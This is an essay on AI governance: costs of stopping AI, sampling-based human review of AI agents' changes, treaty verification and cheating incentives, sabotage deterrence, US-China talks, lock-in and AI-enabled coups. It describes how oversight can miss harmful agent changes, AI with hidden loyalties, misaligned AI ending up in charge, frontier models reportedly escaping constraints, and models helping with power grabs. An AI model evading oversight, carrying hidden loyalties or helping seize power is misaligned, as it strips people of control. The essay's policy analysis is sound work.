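Stopping an AI system will probably cost more as people rely more on AI. Suppose officials suspect that a system will cause $1 trillion of damage unless they stop it for a day. If a day without it costs $100 million, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above 0.01%. If AI runs payments, deliveries and hospitals, and a day without it costs $20 billion, stopping it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 2%. Officials would then need much stronger evidence, and might get it too late.

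Some systems are dangerous to stop suddenly. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed. But their fuel still needed cooling, and three melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power. If people stopped an AI system that balances a power grid or adjusts patients' medicines, something else would need to take over its work.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider making companies move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. An earlier version costs little to keep but may have the same flaw. A different company's model is safer. Trained staff with simpler software are safer still, but they lose their skills if they never use them.

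Netflix runs a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to build services that can survive the loss. Banks, hospitals and government agencies could similarly test whether they can still stop their AI by switching it off in one office for an afternoon. If the office can't work without it for that long, the organization has already lost some of its power to stop it. These drills would cost money every year and rarely seem urgent, so regulators would probably have to require them.

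### Supervisors who can't follow the work

People can also lose the ability to judge when to use an off switch, even if the switch still works. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes a day to the software that trains a company's next model. If careful review takes half an hour per change, the company needs about 63 full-time reviewers. If it instead checks a random 2% of changes, and a harmful project involves 50 changes, reviewers have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. But if they recognise only a fifth of the harmful changes they see, the chance of catching the project falls to 18%.

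A law that requires a person to approve the work would not fix this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Their presence can even do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and gives the agency someone else to blame.

A better rule would require human approval for a few important decisions, such as starting a large training run, changing what a model gets rewarded for, or weakening a monitor. Reviewers could then spend days on each one. Other AI systems could help by explaining the work and looking for faults, and regulators could test the reviewers by inserting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. If the detection rate fell below a set level, the company would have to slow its research until people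 could follow it again.

Such a rule would make human oversight measurable, but it would slow research, so it would have to bind all leading developers, including those in rival countries.

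## Can an agreement between rival states hold?

Strict national rules on AI are much less effective if a rival country doesn't adopt them. If US law made developers wait six months before using each new model, they would lose most of their roughly seven-month lead over Chinese developers and have a strong argument for repealing the law. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, said in an interview with 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that if one side refuses limits, the others have little reason to slow down alone.

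The problem is much smaller for measures that barely slow development. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that their effect could even be positive. If safety work takes up 5% of a developer's compute, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the developer falls behind by about 17 days. A country can therefore require audits, better security and shutdown drills without waiting for other countries to do the same. A halt lasting years would set a country back much further, and few governments would accept one without an agreement.

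### When cheating pays

Suppose a state promises not to train a certain kind of model and then starts a secret project. It gains *G* if nobody detects the project and loses *L* if somebody does, through sanctions, for example. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating pays on average when (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*. It stops paying once *d* exceeds

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

| Gain compared with loss | Detection needed over the whole project | Yearly detection needed for a three-year project |
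|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 21% |
| Twice as large | 67% | 31% |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 54% |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 78% |

Inspectors with a 30% chance of finding a hidden project each year have a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of finding it within three years. That is more than enough to deter cheating if a state would gain as much by going undetected as it would lose by being caught, but far too low if the gain is nine times the loss.

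The formula also assumes that inspectors find the project in time to stop it. Sanctions might not deter a government that already has a decisive lead, so *L* could shrink as the project nears success.

For AI, *G* could be very large. A model that speeds up AI research can help design its successor, so a small lead might grow, especially if everyone else has stopped. A government may also cheat in self-defence if it suspects its rival of cheating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be a national security emergency.

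Shared danger lowers *G*, the gain from cheating. Miailhe cites a 20% risk that AI destroys humanity, a figure he attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other pioneers of the field. If a cheater would gain 9*L* from a secret project but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which it would lose 30*L*, its expected gain is 0.8 × 9*L* − 0.2 × 30*L* = 1.2*L*. The chance of detection needed to deter it then falls from 90% to about 55%. With a 10% chance of disaster, it would be 84%.

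Convincing evidence of danger can therefore strengthen an agreement as much as extra inspectors can, but only if both governments believe the evidence and believe that holding back will avert the disaster. A government that thinks its rival is building the dangerous system anyway will expect to face the danger whatever it does, and may prefer to build the system first.

In September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings that AI could threaten humanity and said his priority was staying ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global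 action* (2026).

### What states could agree to

The main proposals differ most in what happens after a breach.

| Proposal | What states must do | How others check | After a breach | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty halting superintelligence | Keep training below set limits; stop research towards superintelligence | Track chips and data centres; check on research | Other members act to stop it, if necessary by force | Gives notice and helps show that it can't build the banned systems |
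| Inspection agency | Declare large data centres and training runs; admit inspectors | Inspections | On the nuclear model, a report to the UN Security Council | On the nuclear model, three months' notice |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nothing in writing, but avoid racing to superintelligence | Spying | Sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres | No formal exit; it can protect its projects well enough to ignore the threat |
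| Manchester Compact | Follow four broad principles | Independent experts check developers | No penalty announced | No terms announced |

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, has published the most detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using today's AI.

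The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the level in Biden's executive order, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cheater would need either many more chips in one place or a way to combine many small clusters without anyone noticing.

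The exit terms look strict but would be hard to apply. A government that wants to leave to build superintelligence has no reason to help prove that it can't build it. The other members would probably have to treat its departure as a breach and decide whether to use force against a state that might have nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. National bans, such as the one Sanders and Casar have proposed in the United States, could come first, but stopping developers in other countries would still require an international agreement.

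### An inspection agency

An agency can check whatever limits states agree on, including limits much looser than a halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already expressed support for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft treaty borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

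An AI agreement that copied the nuclear model would have an enforcement problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries most able to carry out a secret training run, can each veto a response. The Council could punish a small country for such a run, but not either of them. An AI agreement would need penalties that members can impose without the Council, such as an automatic suspension of chip sales.

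Inspections also depend on governments being willing to request them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Openly accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Random inspections avoid this problem because no government has to make an accusation.

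### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain one another without signing anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals disable the project, and because every state expects this, none tries.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that rival states may be heading by default towards an arrangement in which each can sabotage the other's AI development. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or with corrupting a rival's model, and go as far as destroying data centres or the factories that supply them. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and has the means to stop it.

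The historical precedents for sabotage are only partly encouraging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. The cyberattack on Iran destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges and delayed the programme without ending it, and North Korea built its weapons anyway. None of these targets could strike back on equal terms, whereas China and the United States could.

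*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is promising because it slows both sides, whereas a race would speed them up. But it warns that covert sabotage may become infeasible as surveillance and defences improve. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable. Deciding what should trigger an attack is also hard. From the outside, a data centre training an ordinary model looks much like one training a superintelligence, so a state could start a war over an ordinary model by mistake.

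Deterrence is a poor basis for long-term control because each side has to keep its spies and weapons ahead of the other's defences for decades. It works better as a backup to an agreement. Inspections would give both sides better information, making an attack based on a mistake less likely.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal asks much less of states. In its announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails that Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027:

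- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are specific enough to become rules that set a deadline for reports and give evaluators a right of access. The first is a goal that no developer can yet guarantee to meet for its most advanced models. Burnham has also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. This may matter more than the text, because most governments have nobody who can test a frontier model.

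Loose principles sometimes lead to binding limits. The ozone treaty followed a framework agreement, signed two years earlier, that required no cuts. But in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, dozens of countries renounced war without any means of enforcement, and most of them were fighting again within about 15 years. Principles are more likely to develop into rules if they come with a date for negotiating limits and a body that collects data in the meantime.

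The compact could also delay action at home. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A G20 agreement may take a long time, whereas a country could immediately require developers to report incidents.

### What the United States and China have agreed

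When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's account mentioned further talks on AI and jointly preventing its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

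Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the US-China dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. During the Cold War, operators tested the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour. An AI channel would need similar tests and an agreed list of incidents that each side must report.

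Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

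Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds.

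The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Meanwhile, the United States has tightened its chip controls, and Bessent says American companies' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit what either builds.

### What China wants

In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay containing what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. In the essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take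 the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

青原 blames unilateral export controls and exclusive groups of countries for destroying the trust needed for cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. A follow-up, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), by 求是网, the journal's website, proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also calls for the United Nations to play a central role and for each country to choose its own form of regulation.

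Working together on easy subjects such as flood prediction may build trust, but it gives neither side practice in checking the other's data centres. Miailhe would begin with loss of control and criminal misuse, first with systems to detect and respond to incidents. This seems a better start, because both governments have already agreed to an incident channel, and each would learn whether the other reports honestly.

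China is also writing more rules at home. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'", November 2026). In October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps (AsiaOne, "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry", October 2026). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance (ChinaTalk, "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI", October 2026).

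These controls could help or hinder an agreement. Any country that signs a treaty needs legal power to stop its companies from moving banned technology abroad, and China is now creating that power. It could equally use them to retaliate against American controls. The Chinese controls will not affect weights that Chinese companies have already published.

### Could a state hide a large project?

The worst precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

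An AI treaty could do better, because large data centres are hard to hide. Spies and whistleblowers could also help inspectors find a secret project. Suppose the project employs 500 people, each with a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it. Over three years, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them does. If inspectors have an independent 30% chance of finding it each year, the total chance of detection rises to about 92%. That is just enough to deter a state that would gain nine times as much by cheating undetected as it would lose if caught.

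This help from insiders may not last. If AI systems do most of the research and the project needs only 50 people, the combined chance of detection falls to about 70%. Staff in an authoritarian state may also be much less likely to talk than this example assumes. Agreements should therefore protect and pay whistleblowers, but not depend on them.

### Could a small site be enough?

As algorithms improve, training a given model takes less compute, so a ban on large training runs becomes easier to evade. Suppose an agreement freezes the largest permitted models at today's level, and a cheater has a hundredth of the compute needed to match them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cheater catches up in about four years. If a ban on research slows the gain to 1.3 times a year, catching up takes about 18 years.

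That is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. The research restrictions would be the hardest part of their proposal to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but would struggle to detect a researcher working out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Governments would also have to decide which ideas scientists may publish, which many countries would find hard to reconcile with free speech. A more modest agreement could leave research unrestricted and lower its compute limit every year, but it would gain less time.

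Slow negotiations can leave a compute limit outdated before governments sign it. 青原 notes that governments often take years to agree on a single global standard. If negotiations last three years and efficiency triples annually, a limit proposed at the start will be 27 times too loose by the time they sign. The agreement should therefore specify how the limit will change and let a technical body update it without a new treaty.

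Cheaper training also increases the number of countries that have to take part. If only the United States and China have to take part, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaving, there is a 37% chance that both are still members after fifty years. If ten countries have to take part, the chance that all ten remain is less than 1%. An agreement between two powers could still provide several decades to bring in the others.

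### Does winning the race last?

A state that signs an agreement may still believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. If so, *G* is enormous and hardly any inspection system is good enough. So far, trailing developers have usually caught up within months, which suggests the rewards are smaller. But they caught up partly by copying methods and learning from published models, which they couldn't do with a secret project. AI that does its own research might also extend a lead in a way no earlier model could.

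Nobody can settle this in advance, so an agreement should try to reduce what a member gains by cheating. Members could allow each other to keep training up to the same limit, so that a cheater does not start far ahead. They could also agree to resume training together if anyone breaks the limit. The cheater would then gain a few months instead of years, although everyone would be back in the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

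### Would it freeze today's ranking?

Countries without frontier AI developers have reason to distrust any rule written by countries that have them. According to World Bank figures cited by 青原, a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty drew a similar line between countries with nuclear weapons and the rest.

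A limit on the size of training runs is fairer than it first appears, because it stops the leading countries from pulling further ahead while letting the others catch up to the limit. Restrictions on chip sales instead hold back countries that are already behind, since they fall mainly on those with few chips. An agreement that combines the two would need to guarantee poorer members access to chips in monitored data centres, much as the ozone treaty paid poorer countries to switch chemicals. Without that guarantee, some of them could do better by staying out and renting land and electricity to developers who want to avoid the rules.

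## Could controls last too long or serve the wrong people?

An agreement strong enough to bind rival states for a century would be just as hard to escape if its terms proved mistaken. In the past, people could expect even the worst regimes to end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union 69. Advanced AI might change that by letting whoever holds power keep their rules in force for as long as they like.

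### How AI could make an institution permanent

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, contains the fullest argument that controls could last a very long time. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

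Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions become ambiguous because nobody can ask the drafters what they meant. An institution could instead store an AI system that had learned its founders' intentions in detail, and consult it about new cases. The institution could also correct errors by comparing digital copies. If each of nine copies of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check, the chance that most of them are wrong is about one in 80 million.

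The institution would also need loyal staff. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they retire and die, whereas AI staff could work indefinitely. Their supervisors could test them in simulated crises, reset them often to a trusted version, and use fresh copies of the original system to check copies that had learned more. All this requires solving the alignment problem, which nobody has yet done: building AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough, because the institution needs only human-level AI and, without competitors, can use slow, expensive methods. If people fail to solve even that, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge rather than a return to ordinary politics.

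Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. The argument assumes it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then use AI to watch everyone, if necessary. In 2022, chips with about the computing power of a human brain rented for around $10 an hour, and the price has tended to fall. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of the argument solid and are less sure about the part concerning staff. But dominance is a very large assumption, and they argue mainly that a dominant power could keep its position, not that any power is likely to reach it. They also stress that they are describing what is feasible, not predicting that it will happen.

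### Ten years at a time

Control could last indefinitely even if nobody planned for that at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that can very probably stay in power for ten years uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. It might at first protect only its own position, and later start fixing particular laws in place.

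As with any control, the outcome depends mostly on whether the risk falls over time. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing power in its first ten years:

| Later risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 70 years | Chance of lasting about 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every ten years | 48% | Practically zero |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 73% | 35% |
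| Half as much in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 83% | 81% |

In the last case, other people have their best chance of stopping the government in its first few decades.

MacAskill thinks events this century are fairly likely to have path-dependent effects, meaning effects that could easily have gone another way but then persist. These effects need not be bad. For example, if the United States led in AI and the institutions that followed enforced liberal ideas, the people who wrote its constitution would have shaped the very long-term future.

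### Would it really last?

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that AI would lock in values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software has no fixed lifespan either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that one AI project could get far enough ahead of all the others to take over the world.

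Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of changing values. An institution run by AI could restore earlier versions of its AI systems and ask them to judge the current ones, much as if a firm could bring back its founders as they were on the first day. But a judge restored from 2040 would have to learn a great deal before ruling on a dispute in 2140, and its values might shift as it learned. The institution could respond by avoiding unsettling questions or, at the extreme, by halting technological and philosophical progress. Halting progress would work only if the institution had no rivals, because a rival that kept advancing could overtake it.

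Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, also sees competition as the main reason to doubt that a society could stay locked in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he expects technology to weaken most causes of political change, including death, new generations and natural disasters, but not necessarily attacks from outside. He suggests several ways those might end too. A few months' lead in automating research could become equivalent to a lead of centuries. Major powers might divide up territory and make enforceable promises to respect the borders, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky is far from confident about any of this, but he points out that a society open to change could lock itself in at any time and may then never reopen.

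Doubts that a regime could use AI to hold power indefinitely are reasonable over millions of years, but less reassuring over one or two centuries. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without AI or dominance over other countries. A regime that could replace its soldiers and police with loyal machines would probably be harder to remove.

### When the control is the danger

Several measures that would make AI control durable would also help a government entrench itself. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant institution must stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming similarly powerful rivals. An agency that could monitor every large data centre and shut down any of them would already have much of what it needed to prevent such rivals. Hanson similarly objects to MacAskill's proposals for limiting competition between countries, arguing that a central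 power strong enough to do this could itself cause lock-in.

Surveillance can also serve the wrong people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that AI surveillance and lie detection could help find bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but could equally help an authoritarian government find dissenters. Counting chips is much less open to this abuse than reading what people ask their AI systems, because a record of chips reveals little about anyone's opinions.

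A durable rule can also do harm even when its enforcers are honest. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so the ban came to cover substances that posed almost no risk. In 1992 a court held that regulators had to apply the ban as written to pesticides in processed food, and Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996. A permanent ban on a type of AI could do similar harm if that type turned out to be safe, or if people needed it to defend themselves against something worse.

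### Using AI to seize power

Would-be dictators have always depended on other people. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers sent to the parliament carried out their orders half-heartedly. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law about two and a half hours after he announced it. Drones and robots would have carried out those orders fully unless somebody had designed them not to.

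*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. It identifies three risks, which *The coup that arrived early* summarises. Leaders could have AI workforces loyal only to them, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that others trust, and a small group could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons development and strategy. Together, these risks might make a coup possible even in an established democracy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also describes how the executives of one AI company could come to dominate the United States and eventually the world, after the company's AI moved far ahead of its rivals'.

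Measures meant to protect the public can increase the third risk. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected organisations time to fix their software before others could use the model to attack them. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* calls this a useful precedent, but points out that the restriction let a few private actors decide who could get strategically important technology and who could prepare to defend themselves. When the US government began clearing frontier models for release that summer, it shared this power with the companies, but the power did not spread much further.

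A restriction is less likely to last too long or serve the wrong people if several bodies with different interests have access to the model while it is in force. These might include the legislature's own technical staff, an independent evaluator and, for defensive work, some allied governments. Wider access also creates more chances for theft, so these bodies might use the model on secure servers without receiving its weights.

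Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help with a power grab, as some soldiers do. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help in gaining power at someone else's expense. On average, the models refused only 23.6% of these requests. The rate rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. Many such requests are harmless, such as one from an employee who wants a manager's job, so models should not refuse them all. The tests also switched off the models' reasoning and used single messages that named no illegal means. But the average refusal rate for all power-related requests ranged from 1% to 35% depending on the model, so someone planning a coup could choose a model that refuses less often.

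A model's refusals help least against the people who train it, since those people can remove the refusals. Auditors would have to check the versions used by armies, police forces and the developer itself, and search the training records for signs that the model was given hidden loyalties.

### Rules that expire

One way to keep a control correctable is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The choice of date involves a trade-off. Suppose that at each vote a good law has a 95% chance of renewal and a bad one 60%:

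| Law expires unless renewed every | Good law still in force after 50 years | Bad law still in force after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 77% | 8% |
| 25 years | 90% | 36% |

Frequent votes remove almost every bad law but also four in ten good ones. Good laws can lapse even when almost everyone supports them. A US programme to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists covered about 3,200 high-risk sites until it expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and two years later Congress still hadn't revived it. Neglect can also undermine a review, which will be a formality if the reviewing body has lost its experts in the way Sahoo describes.

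An expiry date can also fail because renewal becomes automatic. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, and parliament renewed the act. An expiry date is useful only if the people voting on renewal don't depend on the person who would benefit.

For AI, it would make sense to treat officials' powers differently from developers' duties. A power to shut down models, read private logs or restrict access should expire unless an independent body renews it, because officials might keep it too long. A duty to protect weights or report incidents should stay in force until legislators vote to change it, with a compulsory review every few years. A ban on publishing a dangerous model must not lapse even for a day, because nobody can undo publication.

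Short terms can also make a strong measure easier to adopt. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the leading country could pause frontier development for one month, then decide whether to extend the pause with better information and better AI advice. He also suggests that a global constitution could start with a version that lasts a year. Readers objected that people who oppose a long pause may resist a short one if its supporters openly hope to extend it, and that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions looks rather like a gradual slide into lock-in. A fixed maximum duration, after which the leaders would need approval from a newly elected legislature, would help address both objections.

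### Several bodies, several keys

Dividing a power among several bodies makes it harder to abuse. If three of five bodies have to agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of being under improper influence, there is about a 0.9% chance that at least three are. If one president appoints the heads of all five, that chance could be close to 10%.

A regulator balanced between political parties can deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to act, but it often splits evenly. After a resignation in August 2019 it had too few members to meet, and it could not enforce the law for most of the next 15 months. An AI regulator designed this way might fail to block a dangerous model if models are allowed by default, or fail to clear a safe one if they need approval. Legislators can limit the damage by requiring fewer votes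 for a short pause than for a permanent ban.

Dividing control among separate key-holders, as with the off-switches proposed for AI chips, raises similar issues. The arrangement can work for years. Since 2010, the organisation that runs the internet's naming system has needed at least three of the seven trusted people at a site to use its main signing key. But key-holders may be less independent than they look. Ronin, a network for moving digital money, required five of nine signatures for a withdrawal. One company controlled four of them and had temporary permission to use a fifth. Nobody cancelled that permission when it was no longer needed, and in March 2022 hackers who broke into the company took about $600 million. Auditors should therefore check who can use each key as well as who officially holds it.

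### Courts and published criteria

Judges can stop officials from exceeding their powers, but secrecy and urgency make this harder. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that approves surveillance for foreign intelligence rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. The court was less lenient than this suggests, because it also had applications changed or withdrawn. However, it usually heard only the government's side. Disputes over frontier models will also involve secret evidence. A court could appoint a cleared expert to argue against the government, and it would need its own technical staff to understand the arguments.

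Judges also need published criteria to review a government's decision to block a model. Without them, a company can hardly prove that the government broke its own rules. Published criteria also let outsiders see whether officials treat two companies alike. But people learn to meet such criteria without reducing the underlying risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed mortgage securities to satisfy credit rating agencies' models, and Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had given its top rating in 2006. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the dangers it tests for and the level of risk it accepts, while keeping the individual test questions secret.

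### Hard to change, but not too hard

Some rules should be difficult to repeal, or the first hostile majority will remove them. But if rules are too difficult to change, people may discard them altogether. The first US constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required all 13 states to agree to any amendment. Rhode Island alone blocked an amendment that would have given the national government a source of income, and New York later blocked another. No amendment ever passed, and in 1787 delegates wrote a new constitution that ignored the unanimity rule. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 had typically lasted only about 19 years, and that those that were easier to amend tended to last longer. This is only a correlation, and stable countries may find it easier to agree on amendments.

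Germany's post-war constitution is a promising model. Parliament can amend it with a two-thirds vote in both chambers and has done so more than 60 times since 1949, but no majority may abolish democratic government or the protection of human dignity. An AI law could similarly protect a few principles, such as people's right to replace those who control the shutdown system, and leave everything else open to change.

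A two-thirds rule can fail when one party wins two thirds of the seats. Fidesz did that in Hungary in 2010 with 53% of the vote. It replaced the constitution within about a year and enlarged the constitutional court from 11 judges to 15. Sweden instead requires parliament to approve a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between, so voters get a chance to object. The delay can last up to four years, which is too long for updating compute thresholds, so only the principles and the division of powers should have this protection.

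AI could make rules much harder to amend than any of these procedures do. MacAskill describes a constitution enforced by an AGI. Copies of the original system would be stored in many places so that later systems could check their rulings against it. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever judges disagreed. Two countries could bind their automated armies to a treaty in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such commitments could persist even if both sides later regretted them.

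The founders could instead include a way to change the rules. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting. The AI would then protect the voting process without favouring any result. This is attractive, but people would have to trust the AI to recognise a fair election and obey the winners. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues more generally that if an AI enforces the laws that protect people, their safety depends on whether that AI cares about them. Until people can verify that it does, an AI enforcer should have a fixed term, and people should control the weapons, the power supply and the decision to renew it.
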